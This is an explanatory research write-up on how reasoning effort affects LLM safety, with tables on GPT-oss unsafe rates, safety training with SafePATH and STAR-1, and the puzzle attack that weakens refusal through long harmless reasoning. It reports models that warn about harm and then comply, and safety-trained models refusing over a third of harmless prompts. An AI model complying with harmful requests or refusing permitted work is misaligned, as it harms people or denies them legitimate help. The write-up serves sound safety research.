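Going from medium to high effort made little difference for short inputs, where the model was already fairly safe, but improved safety by 23 points at 64,000 tokens. Even at high effort, 37% of answers on the longest inputs were unsafe, a worse result than low effort on the shortest inputs.

The team also examined the written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens.

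| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Harm not recognised | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from cases in which the model had previously failed to recognise the harm. Cases in which it warned about the harm and then complied also became less common, but by less, so their share of the unsafe answers rose from just over a fifth at low effort to more than two fifths at medium and high effort. Giving the model more time to notice the harm is unlikely to fix these cases.

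The reasoning was about twelve times as long at high effort as at low effort. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 1,000 tokens, far fewer than the input contained. The extra tokens add up, though, because the setting also applies to harmless requests. Fu and colleagues use effort to diagnose the failures rather than as a defence, and they don't report whether raising it leads to needless refusals.

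They did measure needless refusals for two methods of safety training designed for reasoning models, SafePATH and STAR-1. Both start from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Safe, request stated | Safe, request inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both methods made the model refuse more than a third of harmless XSTest prompts. The refusals don't seem to track harm well, since STAR-1 still left the model unsafe on 45% of the inferred requests. Testing only stated requests would have missed these problems, because the model scored perfectly on them.

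### Reasoning about something else

In the puzzle experiments described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that long harmless reasoning can weaken refusal. This finding is compatible with the benefit of greater reasoning effort, because the two kinds of reasoning are about different things.

When GPT-oss reasons about scattered fragments, it may plainly state the harmful aim they add up to shortly before it answers. Models are much better at refusing aims stated plainly. Puzzle reasoning, by contrast, adds nothing about the request and puts more text between the request and the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal weakened as puzzle reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, while GPT-oss-20b's reasoning at high effort was only about 1,000 tokens long.

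Reasoning about the request does not always protect a model either, since the model can use it to work out how to comply, as s1-32B may have done. Reasoning about whether to answer probably does help. GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning sometimes cites rules about what it is allowed to help with, so longer reasoning gives it more chances to apply them.

An effort setting controls roughly how much a model reasons, but the input can still determine what it reasons about. This may be why a higher setting hardly changed the success of the puzzle attack on GPT-5-mini.
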